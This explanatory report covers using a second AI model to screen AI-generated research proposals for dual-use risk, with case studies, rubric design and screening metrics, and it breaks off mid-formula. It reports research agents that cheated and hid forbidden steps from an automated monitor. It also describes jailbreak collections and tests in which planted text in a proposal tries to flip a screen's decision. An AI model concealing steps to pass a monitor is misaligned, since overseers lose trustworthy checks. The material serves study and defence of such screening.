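# Using a second AI model to screen research proposals for dual-use risk: what it catches and what it misses

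## What is dual-use research, and why screen proposals written by AI?

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results, methods or materials could also be used to cause serious harm. The idea developed in the life sciences, where work that protects people from a disease can be very similar to work that would make the disease worse. Until recently, people wrote the proposals for such research, and colleagues, funders and biosafety committees checked them. AI systems now write proposals too, sometimes faster than people can check them. One response is to have a second AI model screen each proposal for dual-use risk before the work begins.

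The *proposing model* is the AI system that writes the research goal, hypothesis or proposal. The *screening model* is a second AI system that reads the proposal and judges whether it is hazardous. Both are usually large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. A *flag* is a decision by the screening model to stop a proposal or send it to a person for review.

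### What counts as dual use

In its policy on overseeing risky life-science research, the United States Government (2024) defined dual-use research as work with a legitimate purpose that yields knowledge, information, technologies or products that could be used for good or harm. Taken literally, this definition covers a great deal of science, arguably including a cheaper way to make proteins and much of chemistry.

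American officials therefore reserve special review for a narrower class, *dual-use research of concern* (DURC). DURC is life sciences research that, on current understanding, will foreseeably provide something a person could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The potential misuse must also pose a significant threat to something such as public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security.

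A lot hangs on the word "foreseeable". The government's own phrase is "reasonably anticipated", and it means that scientists with the relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident. An outcome that they regard as technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. So the definition calls for a forecast, and two competent experts may well forecast differently. (According to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, federal agencies will revise or replace the 2024 policy under an executive order of May 2025.)

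One example from biology is a study of why one strain of an animal virus spreads more easily than another. Health agencies could use the results to recognise a dangerous strain early, and vaccine developers could use them to prepare for it, but someone else could use them to make a virus spread more easily. Greater transmissibility is on the government's list of experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2025) applies the same category to AI models that learn from biological data. Whether the study also counts as DURC depends on the details. A comparison of strains that already circulate in nature is less likely to qualify than an experiment that experts expect to produce a more transmissible strain.

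AI research can also be dual-use. A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a model answers it instead of refusing. To make models more resistant, researchers collect jailbreaks that work and measure how often they succeed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, as part of a larger project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their jailbreak tests combine several kinds of attack, and a training method scores well only if the model resists all of them. Their purpose was defensive, but a collection of attacks with their success rates would also be useful to someone who wants harmful answers from another company's model. Such a collection would not count as DURC, however worrying it became, because that definition covers only the life sciences.

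### Misuse, accident and harm to participants

A reviewer who looks for "risk" in a proposal may mean deliberate misuse, where the work goes as planned and somebody later uses the results to hurt people. The reviewer may also mean a new hazard that nobody intends. For example, a pathogen may escape from the laboratory, or a model trained to design useful molecules may also be good at designing toxic ones. In the life sciences, *biosecurity* means protecting against theft, misuse and intentional release, while *biosafety* means protecting against accidental exposure and escape.

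The same proposal can carry risks of both misuse and accident, but they show up differently in the text. To judge misuse, a reviewer has to consider what people not mentioned in the proposal could do with the finished result. To judge the risk of an accident, the reviewer needs to know about materials, procedures and containment, and has to guess what the work might produce besides what its author expects. A proposal with two pages on laboratory precautions may not have a sentence on who else could use the findings.

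In this report, dual-use screening covers deliberate misuse and unintended hazards. Harm to research participants is a separate concern, handled by the committees known as institutional review boards (IRBs). A drug trial can endanger its participants without producing anything that could be misused, and dangerous computer modelling may involve no participants.

### Why read the proposal rather than the results

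A proposal is cheap to change. Nobody has yet made the organism, trained the model or published the method, so a reviewer can still ask for a safer strain, tighter containment or a smaller experiment, or can simply say no. Later the options shrink. Pannu and colleagues point out that attempts to constrain the flow of scientific information run into acute practical and legal difficulties, and they would rather put effort into prevention than into controlling harm after the fact. (They are writing about tests of AI models before release, but the reasoning carries over to proposals without much strain.)

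The drawback of screening at the proposal stage is that nobody knows the results yet, so a reviewer can assess everything in the document correctly and still misjudge the project. The United States Government acknowledges in its guiding principles that life-science research can produce unanticipated results, and therefore advises reviewers to evaluate both the experiment and its results throughout a project.

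Screening at this point also calls for a reader with some judgement rather than a list of forbidden words. Pannu and colleagues argue that lists of dangerous pathogens suit this assessment badly, because modern biotechnology can move traits between organisms and because a list gives a false sense of security about whatever is missing from it. They recommend looking at what the work would make possible. Using a language model is attractive because it might be able to do this, while a keyword filter cannot.

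### How much research AI systems now propose

Dual-use screening would not need an automated reader if proposals still arrived at the old pace. Two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026 give an idea of the new pace.

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of cooperating AI agents that run on the company's Gemini language model. A scientist types in a research goal, and the agents generate hypotheses and experimental protocols, criticise them, rank them in a tournament, and rework the winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tracked output quality across 203 research goals, most of them biomedical, with a separate tournament for each. In *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied publication, Google DeepMind described the system's reach as "thousands of research directions" and said it would open a version to individual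 researchers.

People see a small part of this output. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses. The team passed the 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who picked five for the laboratory, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. The oncologists were choosing promising drugs, which is a different job from looking for hazards. (Co-Scientist does have a safety criterion of its own, along with classifiers that flag unethical research goals.)

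Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery. In FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the system generated every hypothesis, chose every experiment and analysed all the data in a search for treatments for a common cause of blindness, while people did the physical laboratory work. Robin suggested a set of candidate drugs, and the team tested ten. It then proposed an experiment to explain the best result, followed by a second set of drugs based on the data from the first. A reviewer who had read the plan at the outset would have seen neither of the later proposals. FutureHouse has also released Robin's code, so other groups can run it without passing through any screen that FutureHouse might set up.

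Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the two papers, reports that both teams stress a scientist would always be in the loop. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scientist is there to judge the science and may know little about biosecurity.

The largest number comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and that robots at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells.

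Smith, Wong and colleagues' technical paper on the project, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures in the six rounds, and 36,000 mixtures over the whole project. These are all variants of one experiment, with the same test protein and different choices and amounts of ingredients, so they wouldn't need 36,000 separate reviews. A plate, which held 78 different mixtures, is a fairer unit to count because GPT-5 wrote its designs a plate at a time, but most of the 480 would still read much alike. The project is therefore good evidence of how fast a model can write designs and robots can carry them out (six months, start to finish), but weaker evidence of a large number of distinct research ideas.

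It also shows how a plan can change as the work proceeds. GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that were not on its list, so the team bought the ones that were available and added them. From the fourth round, the model had a computer, internet access and the best competing paper. Approval of the first round would not have covered any of these changes. However, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in designs within bounds the staff had set.

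AI systems also propose AI research, and the case for an automated reader is perhaps clearest there. Chen and colleagues built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten failings of AI models, such as deception, flattering the user and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents at a time worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed the literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small model with it and posted the score for the others to build on. The best method for a failing was typically chosen from about 150 that received scores. Chen and colleagues say the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

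Cost is another reason to hand research to AI agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Giving agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point did not improve the results, though this may not hold for problems without good ready-made tests. But choosing a direction gives a person one of the chances to notice that a project is a bad idea, and a laboratory that hands the choice to a model loses that chance too.

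In some of this work, a second model already checks methods before experiments run, but mostly for cheating rather than dual-use risk. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, one monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code for each method and approves it only if the method takes nothing from stronger models and uses no test data. Another monitor checks that the code matches the written description. A method could pass both checks and still be dangerous. The checks are still needed, because the team found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and it sometimes involved concealing a forbidden step so that the method would pass the automated review. A screening model that receives only the written proposal has no code to compare it with.

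At Ginkgo, software checked before each run that the robots could physically execute the design. In the first three rounds, another language model, told to act as a principal investigator, also criticised and scored the designs, and the team used the scores to choose among them. Smith and colleagues could not establish that a higher score meant a better design. OpenAI says it assesses the biosecurity implications of such results through its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. Dual-use screening would add a check for hazard at the point where these projects already have checks for quality, feasibility and honesty.

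### The four outcomes of a screen

Suppose a screening model checks each proposal for hazard and either flags it or lets it pass. Letting a hazardous proposal pass is a *false negative*, and flagging a harmless one is a *false positive*.

The two errors harm different people. After a false negative, work that somebody should have stopped or changed goes ahead with an approval, which could make the next reviewer less careful. After a false positive, a scientist waits, a reviewer wastes time, and some useful work may never happen. Research on dangerous pathogens also contributes to vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance, so the harmless proposals that look most alarming may include some of the most valuable. Pannu and colleagues note that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, so most proposals are probably harmless.

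False negatives are also harder to notice. In a harmless example from Ginkgo, two of the 480 plates that passed the design check had basic flaws, which the team discovered only after the robots had run the experiments. On one plate, a small unit-conversion bug had left out nearly all the ingredients, and the reactions made no protein. Failed experiments like this tend to expose the flaw, but a proposal with a misuse risk can run perfectly and produce excellent data, with nothing in the results to show that the screen missed it.

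## How does a second model review a proposal?

A screening model reads a text and either passes or flags it. Most of the design work goes into the model's instructions and the rule that turns its assessment into a decision. Google's Co-Scientist, which uses Gemini agents to write and rank hypotheses, has such reviews built in and is an example of where they can fit in a working system.

### What the screening model reads

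The shortest input to screen is a research goal, which may be a single sentence. A one-sentence goal about why a virus spreads could lead to a comparison of existing strains or to something much more worrying, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. Co-Scientist also accepts goals that run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), along with hundreds of earlier papers. A full proposal describes the experiments, but the important detail may be a single line deep in a long document.

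The model reads this text as part of a prompt, which also contains the instructions. If the instruction were only "Is this dangerous?", the answers would be hard to check or compare. A *rubric*, which is a set of written criteria with a scale for scoring each one, is more specific. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a plan for language models to check manuscripts before human reviewers see them. Three models each receive the same anonymised manuscript and the same four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The rubric also defines the scores. For methodological rigour, a 1 means the study design cannot support the conclusions, and a 3 means the design is adequate but has notable gaps. The plan avoids open-ended requests for a review because earlier work found that such requests lead to overconfident, badly calibrated scores.

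Those criteria concern scientific quality, but a rubric for hazard can look much the same. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a project on screening synthetic DNA, gives a general language model the public database entry for a protein. The model scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the protein's known function calls for review by a human expert. Scores up to 0.2 are for ordinary proteins with no sign of toxicity, such as collagen. The prompt instructs the model to score from the text provided and to use its background knowledge to interpret that text. The same instruction would suit a proposal reviewer, because a model might otherwise react to a topic's reputation and overlook the actual plan. The project's code also includes a prompt without a rubric and another that only states the task, to check how much the scores depend on the instructions.

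Since the proposal and the instructions reach the model together, the model could treat a sentence in the proposal as an instruction. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design changes to genomes, tests for this by counting how often planted text changes a decision from block to allow.

### Scores, reasons and thresholds

A reviewer's score is easier to check if a reason comes with it. Gottweis and colleagues published one of Co-Scientist's reviews in full, for the system's own proposal to treat leukaemia with a compound called KIRA6. The review lists seven assumptions behind the proposal and takes them one at a time. Six come out as plausible, some with reservations, and the seventh, that the compound's toxicity is manageable, comes out as unknown. The final score is 4 out of 5. A scientist who disagrees with the 4 can see which assumption to argue about, although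 the written reasons may not be what actually produced the number. (This was a review of scientific merit, and "safety" in it means side effects in patients. It doesn't show how the system would reason about misuse.)

A threshold turns the score into a decision, and moving it by one point can greatly change the reviewers' workload. In the search for new cancer treatments, Co-Scientist scored pairs of drugs and cancers from 1 to 5, and the oncologists saw only pairs that scored at least 4 and had strong support from a genetic database. Of the 40,696 pairs in one comparison, 1,778 (about 4%) scored 4 or 5. A threshold of 3 would have admitted 8,251 (about 20%). The threshold also affects the workload in a hazard screen, where setting it for the reviewers' convenience may let dangerous work through.

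Testing cannot settle where the threshold belongs. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biosecurity tasks, describes the acceptable level of dual-use risk as a sliding scale that depends on human values and governance norms. It also found that refusal rates differed widely between model providers and concluded that there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety.

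When a rubric has several criteria, the designer must also decide how to combine the scores. The manuscript plan sends a paper on to human reviewers if the mean score across the three models is at least 3.5 and no criterion scores below 2, though the planners intend to adjust these values after a pilot. Averaging makes sense for judging quality, where a strong design can make up for clumsy writing, but much less sense for judging hazard, because a proposal that is alarming on one criterion is still alarming if it is harmless on the other four. A dual-use rubric should therefore probably act on the worst score.

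Sometimes the model gives no score. The BioFirewall project tested language models on 200 protein sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrongly flagged 12 of the 100 benign sequences. That was 18% of the benign sequences it scored, so it must have given no score for about a third of the 100. A designer has to decide in advance how to treat a missing score. If it counts as a pass, an alarming proposal can get through without being scored, and if it counts as a flag, a lot of harmless work will have to wait for a human reader.

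### What follows a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to reject the proposal, as Co-Scientist does with research goals that it classifies as unsafe. This takes no human time, but it means nobody has a chance to notice a false positive. The manuscript plan allows rejection by AI alone only on an opt-in basis and under a stricter condition that involves agreement between two of the three models.

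A flag can also lead to revision. Under the manuscript plan, a paper that falls short goes back to its author with the three models' merged comments. *SafeScientist* (2025) describes an AI research system in which an ethical reviewer's comments lead to a refined draft. However, a proposing model may respond to criticism by improving the description without changing the experiment. The second review must therefore compare the two plans as well as score the new one.

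Alternatively, a flag can trigger human review, which is the purpose of the score in CRC-Screen. Gottweis and colleagues suggest manual review for outputs the system is uncertain about. This is probably the best use of a human expert's time, as long as the model doesn't confidently score hazards as harmless, because the expert would never see those.

### Keyword lists, prompted models and trained classifiers

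The reviewer described so far is a general language model with a rubric in its prompt. A laboratory could also use a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories.

A keyword list costs almost nothing to run, apart from the expert time needed to keep it up to date. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see why it flagged something. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a set of tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes, including a screen of this type. Its list is more sophisticated than the word "keyword" suggests, since it covers functions and families of hazards. Its developers state that the screen reduces dual-use risk without eliminating it, does not replace institutional biosafety review, and does not recognise a hazard described in words outside the list. They also report that its decisions matched expert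 labels in 8 out of 8 cases, but note that the screen itself uses those same cases. The result therefore shows that the screen is consistent with itself, but is little evidence of how it would perform on new material.

Checking a proposal against a list of terms also doesn't show how the proposal uses them. A plan to make a toxin and a plan to make an antidote may contain all the same terms.

A general model with a rubric can often tell these apart, because it can follow how the parts of a plan fit together. It can also compare the stated purpose with the experiments, and recognise a hazard from a description of what it does. It needs no special training, and its owners can change what it looks for by editing the rubric. However, each reading costs money, and a system that produces 150 hypotheses and has three models review each one needs 450 readings before any revisions. The scores may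 also shift when the prompt's wording or the model's version changes, which is a good reason for the manuscript plan to keep its prompts under version control. BioSecBench-Refusal predicts that biosecurity screening will move further in this direction, "from screening words toward agentic reasoning over biology".

Most of the work in building a trained classifier comes at the start, when somebody has to collect labelled examples. Examples of hazardous research are scarce and awkward to store. Once trained, a small classifier can run on very little computing power. It can also pick up patterns that no one has put into words. To recognise hazardous protein functions, BioFirewall uses a classifier built on ESM-2, a model that learned from protein sequences the way a language model learns from text. A general model that reads only an English description of the protein would have no access to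 such patterns.

A classifier is weak on anything its training examples did not cover, and its results can be modest even on the kinds of cases they did cover. BioFirewall's developers rate their protein classifier as good enough to rank sequences by hazard, but not to meet their target when a fixed threshold decides which sequences to flag. They use fixed rules for three other hazards, including changes that a person's children could inherit. Only one of the system's five hazard scores, which estimates the risk that inserting DNA at a given place will cause cancer, has support from real outcomes. It reached an AUROC of 0.605 on data held back for testing. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

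PEN-STACK and BioFirewall both screen biological designs, but a proposal may not contain a sequence yet, only a paragraph about what the researchers hope to build. A general model is the natural choice for reviewing that paragraph, and the other tools become more useful as the project produces designs they can check.

### How Co-Scientist reviews goals, hypotheses and directions

When a scientist enters a research goal, Co-Scientist runs an automated safety evaluation and rejects the goal if it seems unsafe. It also reviews the hypotheses that follow from an accepted goal, because a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous hypothesis. The Reflection agent, which acts as a peer reviewer, makes an initial safety check. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* lists safety, correctness and quality among the things this agent examines. If a hypothesis looks unsafe,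 Co-Scientist leaves it out of the tournament, stops developing it and does not show it to the user.

The system also checks the project as a whole. The Meta-review agent, which summarises the other agents' work, produces an overview of the research directions, and the system alerts the user if one of them looks unsafe. This could catch a project that drifts in a worrying direction through a series of individually reasonable steps. The response is much weaker than at the earlier stages, though. A warning helps a well-meaning scientist who hadn't noticed the drift, but it doesn't stop someone who wanted the project to go that way.

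Hiding a hypothesis has a different drawback, which is that the scientist can't object to a decision she never sees. Gottweis and colleagues partly make up for this by recording the safety review's reasoning and logging all of the system's activity so that auditors can look at it later.

Co-Scientist's second model is the same model in a different role. In the published experiments, all of its agents ran on Gemini 2.0, each with its own instructions. The developers also count Gemini's built-in safeguards as one of their protections. They justify using AI critics by arguing that checking something is computationally easier than generating it. This is clearly true of a sudoku, where a wrong solution breaks a known rule. It's less clear for dual-use risk, because the reviewer has to predict what the experiment will find and what strangers might do with it, which could be harder than writing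 the proposal. The developers also say that language models may not agree with human judgement in specialised fields, so human experts remain crucial.

### The test on 1,200 adversarial goals

Gottweis and colleagues also argue that developers should test each part of such a system separately, including the handling of unsafe requests, the safety of intermediate hypotheses and the accuracy of the internal filters. In their February 2025 preprint, they tested the first of these by using frontier language models (the most capable at the time) to create 1,200 adversarial research goals in 40 topic areas and checking whether Co-Scientist would reject them. They report that the system "successfully passed all checks", and call the analysis preliminary.

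The Co-Scientist team publishes no rejection rate, either overall or by topic. A natural reading of "all checks" is that the system rejected all 1,200 goals, but the phrase could mean other things. The team also gives no results for harmless goals, so the test can't distinguish a good screen from one that rejects everything. Co-Scientist does accept some goals, since it went on to find leukaemia drugs, but nobody outside the team can tell how it treats harmless goals that sound alarming. The team says the test goals are too sensitive to publish, though other researchers can ask for them.

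If Co-Scientist did reject all 1,200 goals, and the trials were independent, its true miss rate is below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence. That is impressive, but it applies only to goals of the same kind, and goals that a language model writes on request may be more obviously harmful than those a careful person would submit. An even spread over 40 topics would also leave only 30 goals in each. Zero misses in 30 is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%, so the test could fail to reveal a serious weakness in one field.

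The safeguards had changed by May 2026. Google DeepMind reports internal and external safety evaluations, as well as independent tests of whether people could misuse Co-Scientist in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The company used the findings to develop its custom classifiers for unethical research goals, which also limit how much unsafe information reaches the user. The announcement gives no error rates for these classifiers. The paper in *Nature* lists five default criteria for hypotheses: fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Its fuller discussion of safety and ethics is in Supplementary Note 7.

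Access has also widened since 2025, when the system was open to a group of trusted testers. The screen now applies to users whom Google knows less well and who probably have a greater variety of goals.

### Turning a legal definition into questions

A company can write its own rubric, but a reviewer at a government agency or a university has to apply the law's definition of dangerous research. Such definitions combine several judgements in one sentence.

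*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, addresses this problem for dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and two recent federal policies prohibit funding for some of the riskier work or require a review of it. RAND starts from the definition of the dangerous class and recommends that federal agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined criteria that both experts and AI systems could use. The framework came out in September as a working paper, a format RAND uses to share recent findings and invite informal peer review. Its summary reports no trial with experts or AI systems, so the framework is best regarded as a proposal for now.

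The older definition of DURC shows how this sort of translation can work. Here is one way to divide it up:

| Phrase in the definition | Question for the screening model | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably anticipated" | Which results would experts in this field expect with a non-trivial likelihood? | A list, with the passage that supports each item |
| "No, or only minor, modification" | What would a person still have to do before the results could cause harm? | Nothing, a little or a lot |
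| "Significant threat" | Who or what could the misuse harm, and how badly? | A score with a reason |

When a review is split into separate questions, two reviewers who disagree about a proposal can find out where they disagree. They may expect different results, or they may expect the same results but disagree about how hard misuse would be. Each question is also easier to test than a single verdict of "DURC" or "not DURC".

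The first question still requires a forecast. Because every part of the definition has to apply, a single mistaken "no" is enough to clear a hazardous proposal. If a model answers each of the three questions correctly 90% of the time on proposals that really are DURC, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the risk of a mistaken "no" remains, which is a reason to send borderline answers to a person instead of treating them as "no".

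### A worked example

In an invented example from AI research, a team wants to train a disinformation detector. The proposing model suggests collecting 20,000 public posts, some honest and some misleading, and asking volunteers to rate how persuasive each one is. The team would train the detector on the posts and then publish everything, including the ratings.

The rubric has five criteria, and scores run from 1 (no concern) to 5 (grave concern). Any score of 4 or 5 raises a flag. The screening model might respond like this:

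| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the results | 3 | A collection of messages ranked by persuasiveness could also help someone write propaganda. |
| Added ability | 2 | The posts are already public, and a simple survey could produce similar ratings. |
| Severity | 2 | Misuse could mislead people, but one dataset is unlikely to make a large difference. |
| Unintended hazard | 2 | The detector might label honest posts as disinformation. |
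| Release plan | 4 | Anyone could download the messages and their ratings, without conditions. |

The release plan's score of 4 raises a flag, and the reason given for the score suggests a fix. The team decides to publish the detector and the posts, but to share the ratings only with researchers who explain what they want them for. The second model then scores the revised release plan 2. Misuse of the results stays at 3 because the ratings could still leak, but no score now reaches 4, so the proposal passes.

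The rule for combining scores matters a lot here. The original five scores have a mean of 2.6, so a rule that flagged only proposals with a mean of 3.5 or more would have passed the first version without comment, and the team would have published the ratings.

A keyword list would not have distinguished the two versions. It would have flagged both, along with most other research on the subject, if it included "disinformation", and passed both if it covered only pathogens and toxins. BioFirewall's protein classifier would have had no protein sequences to classify.

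Some of the volunteers may find the misleading posts upsetting. The screening model should refer that concern to an institutional review board and leave it out of the dual-use score. The rubric should also include a "not stated" option for missing information, and a model that chooses it should send the proposal back to its author with a question. Without that option, if the proposal had left out the release plan, the model would have had to guess a score from 1 to 5, and might well have assumed that the team would be careful.

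## How is the reliability of a screen measured?

Developers measure how often a screen is right by running it on cases whose correct answers they already know and counting its mistakes. Counting mistakes is much easier than getting the correct answers or finding hazardous cases that resemble the ones the screen will be used on.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

A test counts the screen's false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP), along with its correct decisions. True positives (TP) are hazardous proposals that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless ones that it passes. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

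| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of hazardous proposals that the screen flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless proposals that the screen flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged proposals that are hazardous |

Recall means little without one of the others, since a screen that flags everything has a recall of 1 and is useless.

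*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) reports a test of a safeguard on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. At its middle setting, the safeguard flagged 18 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the safe ones. Its recall was 18/30, or 0.60, its false positive rate was 2/30, or 0.067, and its precision was 18/20, or 0.90. These rates illustrate the arithmetic, but they don't show how well a model screens research proposals, because the test used prompts to a language model and the safeguard looked for keywords and near-matches to them instead of asking a second model for a judgement.

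The safeguard also had a shorter word list, which works like a higher threshold, and a longer one, which works like a lower threshold. With the shorter list, it missed 17 of the 30 harmful prompts and flagged 1 safe prompt. With the longer list, it missed 8 harmful prompts and flagged 13 safe ones.

Meng and Zhang prefer the middle setting because it has the highest F1, a single number that gives equal weight to precision and recall. That weighting is hard to defend when a miss could contribute to an epidemic and a false alarm takes up someone's afternoon. They also describe a more flexible rule, in which the user sets the highest tolerable false positive rate and then chooses the threshold with the fewest misses within that limit. A cautious laboratory could instead set the lowest recall it will accept and then choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms.

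### How the base rate changes the result

Half of the prompts in that test were harmful, but the share of research proposals that are hazardous is presumably much lower. Suppose AI systems submit 10,000 proposals and 50 of them are hazardous, a base rate of 0.5%. The 0.5% is invented, and the real rate must vary a lot between fields. With a recall of 0.60, the screen catches 30 hazardous proposals and misses 20. With a false positive rate of 0.067, it also flags about 667 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only 30 of its 697 flags are correct, a precision of about 4%.

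The screen had a precision of 90% in the test, and nothing about it has changed. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, as the general formula shows:

Precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Here are the results for the same 10,000 proposals at each of the safeguard's settings, along with a hypothetical screen that has a false positive rate of 0.01:

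| Screen | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short word list | 22 | 28 | about 330 | 6% |
| Middle word list | 30 | 20 | about 667 | 4% |
| Long word list | 37 | 13 | about 4,310 | under 1% |
| Recall 0.60, false positive rate 0.01 | 30 | 20 | about 100 | 23% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 raises precision to about 23%, whereas catching all 50 hazards with the false positive rate still at 0.067 would raise it to only 7%. A developer who wants reviewers to take flags seriously should therefore reduce the false positive rate first, although this won't help the screen catch the 20 hazards it misses.

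A screen with 4% precision can still be useful. A reviewer who reads the 697 flagged proposals finds 30 of the 50 hazards with about 7% of the work of reading everything. But she also sees 22 false alarms for every real hazard, and may start approving flagged proposals without checking them carefully. The same precision would be far too low for a system that automatically rejected every flagged proposal.

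Rates from such a small test are also quite uncertain. Two false alarms in 30 safe prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 22%, by the exact method Meng and Zhang use for their confidence intervals. For the 9,950 harmless proposals, that means between about 80 and 2,200 false alarms.

### The problem of the correct answer

Ideally, developers would test a screen on a large random sample of real proposals, with a reliable verdict on each. If 0.5% of proposals were hazardous, they would need about 20,000 to get 100 hazardous ones, and experts would have to read them all. The laboratories and agencies that hold the most worrying proposals also have good reasons to keep them confidential. Finished research is easier to collect. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened 52,000 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. But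 collecting more documents doesn't provide the correct verdicts needed to test a screen.

Experts can supply the answers, though they may disagree about a proposal. When hazards are rare, even a low rate of expert error can make a good screen look poor. Suppose experts label the 10,000 proposals, recognise all 50 hazardous ones, and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as hazardous. That adds about 100 wrong labels, so two-thirds of the proposals labelled hazardous are harmless. A perfect screen would flag only the 50 that are truly hazardous, so its measured recall would be 33%.

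Results also depend on what the developers count as a mistake. The *BioFirewall* screen for AI-designed changes to genomes flagged 6.8% of the 605 genes that its developers classed as clearly benign. It also flagged all 120 genes in a separate group that are sensitive to dosage, meaning that too much or too little of the gene's product can do harm. The developers counted those 120 flags as correct. This seems reasonable, but classing the 120 genes as benign would raise the false positive rate from 6.8% to about 22%.

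Real cases are hard to get, so developers tend to write their own. They will probably make the hazard in each proposal fairly obvious, partly so that colleagues agree on the label, and they may drop cases where colleagues disagree. A screen can then do well on the remaining proposals by recognising obvious signs of hazard.

A test set with too many obvious hazards can inflate recall. Suppose a screen catches 95% of obvious hazards and 30% of subtle ones. Its recall is 88.5% on a test set where 90% of the hazards are obvious, but only 36.5% in use if 90% of the hazards in real proposals are subtle. Nobody can correct a real screen's measured recall for this difference without knowing what share of the hazards in real proposals are subtle.

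Test writers can deliberately make the cases harder. *BioSecBench-Refusal* has a Red-Team set, in which an agent should uncover a hidden threat, and a Routine set of legitimate research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* explains that the Routine tasks were full of words likely to set off a filter, such as "pathogen", while the writers tried to keep obvious warning words out of the Red-Team tasks. The sets are designed so that a screen that reacts only to vocabulary should do badly. However, the writers chose how many threats to hide and how well to hide them, so recall on the Red-Team set is not an estimate of recall in a working laboratory.

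A test may also measure something other than the model's judgement. When LatchBio asked agents to judge whether to accept or refuse a task without carrying it out, most of the refusals came from a filter that the model's provider runs separately. If a developer counted those refusals as flags, the agent's score would include decisions the agent didn't make, and it could change when the provider adjusted the filter.

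### What a perfect score proves

Some screens miss nothing in their tests. Suppose a screen's true miss rate is *m* and the test has *n* independent hazardous cases. The chance of catching all of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%, because with a higher miss rate the test would very probably have produced at least one miss. Solving the equation gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* unless *n* is small. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.)

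A screen that catches all 240 hazardous cases in a test may still miss up to 1.25% of such cases. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases. The same calculation works for false alarms. *BioFirewall* reports no refusals among 288 legitimate cases and an upper bound of 1.03% on wrongful refusals, which is almost exactly 3/288. The bound is much looser for very small tests. Even if the 8 cases in the *PEN-STACK* test had been new to its keyword screen, 8 correct answers would have been compatible with an error rate of 31%.

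As with Co-Scientist's 1,200 adversarial goals, the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 24 hazardous proposals and has a language model reword each one nine times, making 240 in total. A screen that flags one version will probably flag the other nine, so the bound is closer to 3/24 (12.5%) than to 3/240 (1.25%).

### Agreement beyond chance

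When there is no agreed correct answer, researchers can at least measure whether reviewers agree with one another. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure if almost every proposal is harmless. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 proposals and flag 5 each, but only 1 proposal is flagged by both. They agree on 92% of the proposals, because they both pass 91 and both flag 1, but they disagree on 8 of the 9 proposals that at least one of them flagged.

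*Krippendorff's alpha* is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

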